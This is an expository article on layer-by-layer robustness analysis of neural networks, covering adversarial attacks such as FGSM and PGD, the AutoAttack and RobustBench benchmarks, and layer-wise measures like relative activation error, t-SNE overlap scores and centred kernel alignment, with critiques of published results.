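# Layer-by-layer robustness analysis of neural networks

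## What accuracy under attack measures and what it leaves out

Layer-by-layer robustness analysis is the study of where in a neural network an attack on the input, or a corruption of it, takes effect. Most robustness research looks only at the network's output. Researchers perturb a set of test inputs and report the robust accuracy, which is the share that the network still classifies correctly. This is enough to rank networks and defences, but it doesn't show which part of the network turned a barely altered picture of a cat into the label "dog", and anyone who wants to repair the network needs to know that. Layer-by-layer methods use the same attacks as this end-to-end test, so they have some of the same weaknesses.

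A neural network is a chain of functions, which engineers call layers. Write x for the input; for an image, x is the list of its pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one:

h₀ = x,  hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁)  for k = 1, …, K.

The numbers in hₖ are the activations of layer k, and together they form that layer's representation of the input. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one score (a logit) per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(f(x), y), which is large when the scores favour a class other than the true label y.

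### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial input is an ordinary input x plus a perturbation δ that an attacker has chosen to cause an error. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured in a given norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value can change by at most ε; under the ℓ₂ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change can be at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the network and y is the correct label.

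The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does this in a single step. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the input near x. The gradient g = ∇ₓL(f(x), y) lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, so the best move for a straight-line loss is to push every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

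The loss then rises by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so many tiny pushes add up. If each |gᵢ| were 0.05, FGSM at ε = 8/255 would raise the loss by about 4.8. Random pushes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the loss by about 0.09, which is smaller by a factor of about 55 (roughly the square root of 3,072). This cancellation largely explains how a network can withstand noise and still fail under attack.

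Real losses curve, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)) ).

The operation Π returns the result to the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips every pixel value to within ε of its original. PGD can succeed much more often than FGSM. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, ran both attacks on 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Against a vision transformer at ε = 4/255, FGSM succeeded 64.5% of the time and PGD with 20 steps succeeded 99.7% of the time.

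Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, attacks the current network at every training step, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. The trainer looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget. No one can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses an attack to approximate it. If that attack is weak, the trained network can fail against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM inputs at ε = 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% of images under a stronger attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) states more generally that training on the examples of one attack can overfit the network to that attack.

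### The standard test and its leading scores

Evaluators therefore combine attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four of them, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size during the search. One maximizes the ordinary training loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither this ratio nor any prediction, but it can shrink the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. The third attack searches for the nearest point that the network labels differently. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

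The main public record of results is RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers. As of April 2026, the top network in its CIFAR-10 table at ε = 8/255 was a large adversarially trained network from 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training data included 300 million added synthetic images. The adversarially trained network from the 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues that made PGD training standard has 44.04% robust accuracy. A network without any defence gets 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

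The training that produces these scores lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with conventionally trained ones. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models at this budget, the comparison used exactly the same architecture, and the robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top score describes the best submitted network and may trail current research.

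### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better attack might have found it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for the images tested, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images in *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard. The same network has 58% robust accuracy under a simple PGD attack, 54% under the first of AutoAttack's PGD variants, and 52% after the second variant fools one more image.

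Gaps of this kind persist on full test sets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a network with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. One small five-layer network on the leaderboard has such proofs for 32.24% of the test images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and such low clean accuracy is the usual reason people accept upper bounds instead.

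The bound is loosest under gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when they become useless to an attacker although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. For example, a layer that rounds its activations to whole numbers has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, but a small change that crosses a rounding threshold still moves the layer's output by a whole step. Croce and colleagues try to keep such defences off the leaderboard with three entry rules. The network's gradients with respect to the input must in general be non-zero, its computation must contain no randomness, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They write that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much, though they make an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

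The rules do not catch everything, so RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. One entry, which adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators tested it on adversarial images made against the original network, without the block. The original network scores 66.56% by itself, so the block did not improve robustness, despite an apparent gain of nearly five points under AutoAttack.

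MeanSparse is a more recent case and more relevant to layers, because it suppresses small variations in the network's internal activations around their mean. Adding it to the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 table raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaces the new operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, below the original 73.71%. Bunzel's survey ranks by AutoAttack alone, so it puts MeanSparse first in all four of its categories, while the tables of Croce and colleagues don't put it first in any.

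| Test | MeanSparse under AutoAttack, in Bunzel | MeanSparse in Croce and colleagues | Leading model in Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

The differences are only two or three points, but they are enough to change whether the modification appears to help. Anyone who edits a layer and measures the benefit with a fixed attack risks the same wrong conclusion.

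### Worst cases and ordinary noise

The evidence that robust accuracy measures general reliability is poor. Rossolini took the direction of each successful attack and drew random perturbations of the same size that leaned towards it, with a parameter κ for the strength of the lean (κ = 0 is pure noise). On a standard ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255, PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every image, but perturbations that leaned slightly towards the PGD direction fooled it only 3.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the cruder FGSM. The stronger attack had found narrower and less typical regions of error. What counts as a slight lean is a judgement (Rossolini sets κ at the fourth root of the number of input values, about 19 for ImageNet), but the rate for PGD was lower than for FGSM across the range of low κ. Training against attacks also does not protect against every natural corruption. Croce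 and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 74.4% accurate in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, although they add that such training does help on average over many types of corruption. A layer that looks weak under PGD may therefore matter little in fog, and vice versa.

### Two networks with the same score

Even if the attack is as strong as possible and the robust accuracy is exactly right, that accuracy does not show which layers amplify a perturbation. For example, suppose the three layers of network A stretch a certain perturbation by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 10, while those of network B stretch it by 10, 1.5 and 1.2. Both networks stretch it by a factor of 18 overall. A perturbation of size 0.1 grows to 0.12, 0.18 and then 1.8 in network A, and to 1, 1.5 and then 1.8 in network B.

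| | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| Network B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

If a shift of 1.5 in the output is enough to change the predicted class, both networks fail, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish them. But a monitor placed after the second layer would detect a large disturbance in B and almost none in A. Each row of the table is a layer profile, which is one measure computed at every layer and read as a curve over depth. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) found this kind of difference between real networks, in two image classifiers that both fell to nearly zero accuracy under attack.

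The profile does not show which layer to repair, however. Halving the factor of 10 in network A reduces the total stretch from 18 to 9, and so does halving the factor of 1.2. The layer where the curve is steepest is the best one to repair only if its stretch factor is also the easiest to reduce without hurting clean accuracy, which the profile does not measure.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

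The question "which layer is responsible?" can mean more than one thing. One meaning is which layer's activations change most under attack. To find out, one runs the network on the clean input and on the perturbed input and compares the activations at each layer. The difference at a given layer is called its drift. Drift takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't show whether the change affected the output.

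A different question is where undoing the change would restore the correct output, and answering it requires intervening in the network. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on the perturbed input, replaces some activations with those from the clean run, and checks whether the correct output returns. In a strict chain of layers like the one defined above, each layer depends only on the one before it, so replacing all the activations at any layer fully restores the output, and the test cannot tell the layers apart. The test becomes informative when the experimenter replaces only some of a layer's activations. Many modern networks allow this because each of their blocks adds its own contribution to a running total, so the experimenter can restore a single contribution and leave the rest as they were in the perturbed run.

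Finally, someone fixing a network wants to know which weights to retrain or where a new component would help. Because the modified network does not exist yet, the only direct way to find out is to build it and run a new attack on it, preferably an adaptive one, for the reasons that MeanSparse illustrates.

The three questions can have different answers even in a tiny network. Suppose two blocks each add to a running total, and a final layer reads the class from that total. An attack shifts block 1's contribution by 10 in a direction the final layer ignores, and block 2's by 1 in a direction the final layer relies on. Drift is greatest at block 1, but only restoring block 2 brings back the correct class. The best repair may be to neither block. If the running total also holds a feature that the attack doesn't change, retraining the final layer to rely on that feature would solve the problem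 without changing either block. An experiment that examined all three questions in language models also found that the answers differed.

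## Measuring activation drift as relative error: the Layer Sustainability Analysis toolkit

To find the layer whose activations change most under attack, one needs a way to compare drift between layers. The raw length of the drift is a poor guide, because one layer may output 100 numbers near 1 and the next 50,000 numbers near 20. In *Layers Sustainability Analysis framework (LSA)* (2022), Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani offer a Python toolkit that divides each layer's drift by the size of its clean activations. The result is the layer's relative error:

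rₖ = ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖ / ‖hₖ(x)‖

Here x′ is the perturbed version of x, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A relative error of 0.10 means the drift is a tenth as long as the clean activations.

Researchers were comparing clean and perturbed activations well before this toolkit appeared. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes small perturbations as "progressively amplified" through a network, and trains an image-cleaning network to shrink the difference they cause at one chosen layer. That method needs no common scale because it uses only one layer, but the toolkit ranks a network's layers against each other and so needs one.

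### How the toolkit flags a layer

The user trains the network in the ordinary way, then attacks it to get a perturbed copy of each test input. The toolkit runs both copies through the network and records the output of every learnable layer, meaning every convolutional or fully connected layer. It computes the relative error for each layer on M randomly chosen inputs, and pools all of these values into one mean μ and one standard deviation σ. It then flags layer k if

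rₖ − μ > ησ,

where η is a cut-off that the user tunes. The developers go on to penalise relative error at the flagged layers during adversarial training.

Suppose a network has five layers with relative errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.20. With η = 1 the threshold is about 0.40, so the toolkit flags the third layer. With η = 2 the threshold is about 0.605, so the toolkit flags no layers.

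Setting η = 2 cannot flag any layer in a five-layer network. Even if four layers had no drift and the fifth had a relative error of v, μ would be 0.2v and σ would be 0.4v, so the threshold μ + 2σ would equal v, which the fifth layer would not exceed. In a network of n layers, no layer's average can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The smallest network in the developers' tests has four learnable layers, so any η above 1.74 flags none of them.

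Pooling over inputs makes the threshold harder to predict. Suppose the five values above are averages over two images, one with half that drift at every layer and the other with 1.5 times that drift. The mean is still 0.20, but σ rises to about 0.25. At η = 1.9 the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.67, and the third layer is no longer on the list, although no layer's average has changed.

The rule also compares each layer only with other layers of the same network. If every relative error doubled, μ and σ would double too, and the rule would list the same layers. The list therefore can't show which of two networks an attack disturbs more.

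### Inherited and added drift

Each layer in a chain receives the drift of the layer before it, so a high relative error may be mostly inherited. Dividing each layer's value by the previous one gives the factor by which that layer changed it. For the example above, with a relative change of 0.05 in the input itself:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
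| Relative error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Factor | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Layer 3 stands out in both rows. But layer 4 has a higher relative error than layer 2, even though layer 2 doubled the drift it received and layer 4 removed three-quarters of its own.

The toolkit can also flag the wrong layer. Suppose the relative errors of five successive layers are 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50. With η = 1, the toolkit flags only the last layer, which raised the error by just 11%. Layer 2 multiplied the error by five, but the toolkit misses it because 0.10 is well below the mean.

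Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, report real values that show the same problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise malicious computer traffic and measured the same ratio, which they call the Layer Vulnerability Score. In the first epoch (pass over the training data), layer 1 scored 0.1562 and layer 2 scored 0.1715. By the 20th epoch, the scores were 0.1247 and 0.1140. Layer 2 therefore raised the relative error by about 10% in the first epoch and lowered it by about 9% in the 20th. Nasir and colleagues take a high score to mean that a layer "significantly amplifies adversarial perturbations", but in both epochs most of layer 2's score came from error already present in layer 1's output.

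The fall in the scores over training is harder to interpret, because the published algorithm computes them on the training attacks, and the perturbation budget for those attacks grew from 0.015 in the first epoch to 0.3 in the last. Each attack started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of 0.01. At a budget of 0.3, the random start contributes more to the perturbation's length than the steps do, so much of the final score may reflect a response to noise.

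An experiment on vision transformers gives more direct evidence that drift in late layers comes from earlier ones. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), neutralising the attack's effects in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while neutralising them only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. The neutralisation must have been partial, since fully restoring the last layer would also have restored the prediction. A diagnostic that flagged a late layer in such a network would have identified a layer where this remedy did not help.

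The factor has its own weakness, because it can rise even when the drift shrinks. Suppose the clean activations have length 10 and the drift has length 1, in a different direction. The next layer multiplies the clean direction by 0.1 and the drift's direction by 0.9. The clean activations now have length 1 and the drift 0.9, so the relative error has risen from 0.1 to 0.9 even though the layer shrinks both. Nasir and colleagues justify their score with a bound on how much a layer's weights can stretch the drift, but that bound applies to the drift's absolute length and doesn't limit the relative error.

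Something similar probably happens in the early layers of image classifiers. An edge-detecting filter outputs almost nothing on a smooth patch of sky but responds to pixel-by-pixel changes. Its relative error can be large simply because its output on the clean image is small.

### Profiles of four networks

The developers tested four networks: a small multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) on points from two interleaved half-circles, a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and the larger convolutional networks VGG-19 and WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They perturbed the inputs with PGD, FGSM and four kinds of random noise (Gaussian, salt, pepper and speckle).

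In every network, Khalooei and colleagues found higher relative errors under attack than under noise, and much higher ones under PGD than under FGSM. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget can be larger. If both attacks had the same budget, PGD must have produced more drift by choosing a better direction.

The comparison with noise is less clear. The developers give the Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 1, which on a 0-to-1 pixel scale is about 32 times the CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255. If they added it at that strength, it's surprising that the attacks still caused more drift. If they scaled it down first, the result depends on the scaling. Rossolini avoided this problem by making the random perturbations the same size as the attacks.

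For a VGG network, the developers also report that the curves rise and fall at similar layers under attack and under noise. The peaks may therefore reflect the network's architecture and the scale of its activations more than anything specific to attacks. A network can classify noisy images correctly and still have a peak at the layer the toolkit flags under PGD.

The published text is inconsistent about which layers those are. The table below compares the layer the developers name when reporting the profiles with the layer they call most vulnerable when choosing where to apply their training penalty. Layer numbers start at 0.

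| Network | Layer named with the profiles | Layer named when choosing the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron | 2 | 2 |
| Small convolutional network | 2 | 0 |
| VGG-19 | 0 | 1 |
| WideResNet | 1 | 1 |

The first list probably contains an error. The text gives "2, 0, and 1" for the last three networks, but those numbers match the second column if they refer to the perceptron, the small convolutional network, and the two CIFAR-10 networks together. Anyone building on the result for the small convolutional network or VGG-19 should recompute the profile first.

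On either reading, relative error is highest at the first or second learnable layer in both CIFAR-10 networks. Drift is smaller relative to the clean activations after that peak, but the attack can still succeed. This doesn't fit a simple account in which drift grows steadily until it overwhelms the output.

### How the measuring point changes the result

A layer's relative error stays the same when all its activations are multiplied by a constant, because the constant cancels, but it changes when a constant is added to them. Many networks contain layers that add constants. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts each activation's average over the training data, then divides by the activation's standard deviation.

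Suppose a convolutional layer outputs 10 and 12 on a clean image, and 10 and 13 on the attacked one. Both activations have an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, follows batch normalisation.

| Measuring point | Clean | Attacked | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the convolution | 10, 12 | 10, 13 | 0.06 |
| After batch normalisation | −1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0.71 |
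| After the ReLU | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1.00 |

The disturbance is the same in every row, but the relative error is about 16 times as large at the end as at the start. If only some layers of a network had batch normalisation, they could stand out in the profile for this reason alone.

The choice of measuring point matters in practice because the developers describe the method as measuring learnable layers, while the *Layers Sustainability Analysis framework (LSA)* package by default measures at activation functions such as ReLU and ELU. In the version of VGG-19 they tested, a batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each convolution, as in the table. The defaults also skip any layer without an activation function after it, which usually includes the output layer. Users can move the measuring points and should report where they put them.

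### Harmless and harmful change

Relative error counts all drift equally, whether or not it affects the prediction. For example, if a network's output layer gives two classes the logits 2 and 0, adding 2 to both leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but produces a relative error of 1.41. Lowering the first logit by 1.1 and raising the second by 1.1 changes the predicted class but produces a relative error of only 0.78.

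*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of numerical precision, corrects for this at the output. It first defines amplification as the relative change in the logits divided by the relative change in the input. It then replaces the ordinary length of the logit change Δz with one based on

Δzᵀ F Δz,  where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and p is the list of predicted probabilities. For small changes, this quantity is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With two classes it reduces to p₁p₂(Δz₁ − Δz₂)², which is zero for the harmless change above and about 0.51 for the harmful one. To apply the same correction to a hidden layer, one would also need to know how each direction of drift at that layer affects the logits, and the toolkit's ratio contains no such information.

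Small drift can also greatly reduce accuracy. Nasir and colleagues' final network had an average relative error of only 0.114 at its last hidden layer in training, yet it classified just 33.18% of inputs correctly under PGD, which is worse than random guessing between its two classes.

*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) computes a different layer-by-layer measure, k-volatility, for several language models that classify film reviews, and compares it with the models' vulnerability to a word-substitution attack. The late layers had low average scores in almost all of the models, but these layers' scores predicted vulnerability best. This doesn't directly refute the toolkit, since k-volatility isn't relative error, but it shows that the layer with the highest score need not be the most informative one.

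*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) instead compares heat maps. It applies Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter for a class, at every layer of VGG-16. It then computes the similarity between the clean and attacked heat maps, with Gaussian noise as a comparison. This method gives less weight to drift that is irrelevant to the class, but it still compares two runs without intervening in the network.

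Relative error has the same limitation. In the previous section's two-block example, the toolkit could have ranked the harmless block first. The toolkit flagging a layer is therefore only a reason to test that layer, for instance by activation patching.

### The code and later uses of the measure

Version 1.0.4 of the *Layers Sustainability Analysis framework (LSA)* package is about 7 kilobytes of compressed source code. Its documented example takes one clean sample and one perturbed sample and returns a list of relative errors, so users have to supply the attack themselves. The example doesn't compute μ and σ or flag layers. The documentation recommends a fixed random seed and deterministic settings, and warns that some GPU operations can still vary between runs. Its sections on analysing a network and on adversarial training both end with "To be completed", as they do in a copy of the repository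 on GitHub.

The ratio is easy to reinvent. Nasir and colleagues present their version as a new metric, and they don't mention the toolkit in their review of earlier work. They also propose using it to detect attacks in a running system, which would treat an input as adversarial if its score at any layer exceeded a threshold. But computing the score requires both the clean and the perturbed version of the same input, and a deployed system receives only one of them.

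In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) detect adversarial inputs without needing clean copies for comparison. Like Layer Sustainability Analysis, their method starts from the observation that attacks affect some layers more than others. They train a small regression model to predict a network's deeper activations from its early ones, and a large prediction error suggests that an input is adversarial.

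## Comparing whole representations of clean and perturbed inputs

Relative error measures how far an attack moves one image at a given layer, but not where the image ends up relative to other images. Later layers can probably still separate it from the nearest image of another class if the distance between the two is ten times the size of the shift, but they may not if that distance is only half the size of the shift. Some researchers therefore compare the positions of many images at once, treating each image's activations at a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

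### The t-SNE overlap score

Valentim and colleagues count how many attacked images stay close to their clean versions. For each layer, they plot the clean and attacked images on one two-dimensional map using t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together when it maps high-dimensional points. For every clean image, they measure the distance on the map to the nearest clean image of a different class. If the attacked version is closer than that, they count the pair as overlapping. The layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap.

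Suppose a clean cat image lies 5 units from the nearest clean image of another class, a dog. The clean cat and its attacked version overlap if they are 3 units apart, but not if they are 6 units apart. Direction doesn't matter, so they still overlap if the attack moves the cat 4.9 units straight towards the dog.

Valentim and colleagues tested WRN-28-10, a WideResNet with 28 convolutional layers, and DENSER, which has 10 convolutional layers and an architecture produced by evolutionary search. The networks correctly classified 94.84% and 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images, respectively, but almost none under attack. The researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and repeated the analysis on ten random halves of the test set.

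In both networks, the score was close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 at the end. Under an ℓ₂ attack with ε = 0.5, WRN-28-10's score fell below 0.4 at the 23rd of its 28 convolutions and stayed below it, so the last six convolutions (21%) had low scores. DENSER's score fell below 0.4 only at the last of its 10 convolutions.

The scores fell earlier under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, perhaps only because the perturbation was larger. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74, about 3.5 times the ℓ₂ budget.

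DENSER's profile under the ℓ∞ attack also shows that the first sharp drop in score can be misleading, because later layers may largely reverse it. The score dropped sharply at one convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, then fell to zero by the last convolution. Either the intermediate layers discarded most of the difference between clean and attacked images, or the first drop was partly an artefact of the map.

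t-SNE could well introduce artefacts because it preserves neighbours much better than distances, and the overlap score depends on distances. t-SNE spreads out dense groups of points and compresses sparse ones, so 5 units on one layer's map may not mean the same as 5 units on another's. Computing the score from the original activations, which its definition allows, would be a useful check.

The comparison between the networks also rests on one trained copy of each. When Valentim and colleagues retrained the models, they could not reproduce the results of the pre-trained WRN-28-10, and they suggest that the training method may influence robustness. The gap between the 23rd convolution and the last may therefore come from the two particular sets of weights more than from the two architectures.

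### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no map. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To compare clean and attacked inputs at one layer, take n images and write the layer's activations for the clean versions as the rows of a table C, and those for the attacked versions as the rows of a table P. Subtract each column's average from that column. The most common version, linear CKA, is then

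CKA = ‖PᵀC‖² / (‖CᵀC‖ · ‖PᵀP‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA can also be calculated as the cosine similarity of two n × n tables, one for the clean images and one for the attacked images. Each entry in a table is the dot product of the centred activations for two images from that set. It is large and positive if the layer represents the two images alike. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

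Linear CKA doesn't change when all the points are rotated, reflected, uniformly rescaled or shifted together. This helps when comparing two separate networks, whose neurons have no common order. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), linear CKA reliably matches corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random starting weights, while several other measures don't. But clean and attacked images pass through the same network, where the next layer's weights are fixed, so a shift or reflection can change that layer's output without changing the CKA score.

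In a toy example, a layer has one activation, which is −1 for each of two clean cat images and 1 for each of two clean dog images. The network outputs "dog" if the activation is positive.

| Activations under attack | Errors | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.00 |
| 9, 9, 11, 11 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

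In the last row, the attack fools the network on every image, but CKA is 1 because the attack has swapped the two classes exactly. A CKA near 1 therefore doesn't prove that an attack has done no harm, although real attacks on ten-class networks are usually less tidy because they push each image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

The number of images also affects the similarity scores. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable scores with about 10,000 images, but one that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

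### Small drift early, large drift late

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, computed CKA between the representations of clean and attacked images at every layer of several networks. They used WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on two small subsets of ImageNet, and attacked the images with 20 steps of PGD. In the undefended networks, CKA began near 1 and fell to almost zero by the final layer, though on the ImageNet subsets it stayed high for up to a third of the layers. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

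The t-SNE scores show the same pattern in undefended networks, with little drift in early layers and much more in late ones. In the Layer Sustainability Analysis results, relative error instead peaked at the first or second learnable layer of both CIFAR-10 networks. The two findings are compatible because CKA measures drift relative to the differences between images.

Suppose a layer places 50 of 100 images at −1 and the other 50 at 1 along a single direction. An attack then moves every image by 0.5, each in a new direction at right angles to all the others. The relative error is 0.5 for every image, which is high, but CKA remains above 0.999 because the two groups keep their positions along the original direction. Early layers may respond to attacks similarly, since a pixel pattern that gives an edge filter a high relative error can still be small compared with the difference between two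 photographs.

The near-zero values at the end of the curve are less informative than the point where it starts to fall. The attacker chooses the perturbation to change the output, so a successful attack should disturb the last layers. Cianfarani and colleagues also found that pairs of images from the same class contribute more to CKA as depth increases, so near the output the score largely reflects whether images are still grouped with their own class, which robust accuracy already measures.

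Cianfarani and colleagues conclude from the early part of the curve that the first layers are robust even in undefended networks. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) object that CKA can be high in early layers even between networks that behave very differently. They test compatibility directly by model stitching, joining the first blocks of one frozen network to the remaining blocks of another and training only a simple connecting layer.

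Their main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. When they trained the connecting layer for ordinary accuracy, robust and undefended networks could be joined at every depth with good ordinary accuracy. But robust accuracy disappeared when the front came from an undefended network and included more than the first few blocks. Training the connecting layer on attacked images restored some robustness when the join was very close to the input, but no meaningful robustness at later joins. Two robust networks joined in that way stayed robust, so the connecting layer alone did not cause the loss.

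The early blocks of an undefended network can therefore undermine a robust second half, even though Cianfarani and colleagues measured high CKA in the early layers of such networks. Part of the failure may occur because the second half was trained on different features from those the early blocks produce. Experiments that retrain parts of a network also suggest that the early layers contribute to the vulnerability, despite the small drift there.

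### Similarity and robustness

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, come close to arguing that similarity between clean and attacked representations makes a network robust. They trained ResNet-50 networks in the usual way with labels, by contrastive learning, and by contrastive learning with labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar activations, and its basic form uses no labels. With all three methods, clean and attacked representations diverged most towards the final layers under standard training, and adversarial training made them more similar.

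In the contrastive networks, similarity between clean and perturbed representations still dipped in the middle layers after adversarial training without labels and then ordinary training of a final classifier. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels reduced this dip and raised robust accuracy. In a separate test, a larger perturbation budget during training increased similarity, mainly in the later layers. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that increasing similarity improves robustness, especially near the end of the network.

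Their experiments don't establish this, because each change in training altered both similarity and robustness. The results of Cianfarani and colleagues also include a counterexample. Among their adversarially trained WideResNets, robust accuracy rose from 42.9% in the narrowest network to 48.9% in the widest, but the representations of clean and attacked images diverged more as width increased. Even the widest network misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, although its representations of clean and attacked images stayed similar through most of its depth.

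CKA can also be used to track how a layer changes during training. Cianfarani and colleagues compared each layer's activations on clean images during training with its activations at the end of training. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the first two of WRN-28-10's three groups of blocks came close to their final state within ten epochs. The later layers kept changing, and changed most after about epoch 30, when the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. The researchers infer that the deeper layers were overfitting and suggest reducing those layers' capacity. The pattern disappeared when they used TRADES, another form of adversarial training, so it may not hold for robust training in general.

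They also found that distant layers resemble each other far more in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones, and interpreted this as a lack of specialisation. However, *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high CKA between two layers shows that they arrange the inputs similarly, not that the layers between them do nothing.

### How far to trust CKA

A low CKA can come from a handful of images. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider two identical copies of a layer's activations and move part of one copy a distance c in some direction. If only one image moves, CKA approaches the following value as c grows:

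1/(n − 1) · ‖a‖² / (average of ‖a‖² over all images) · √d

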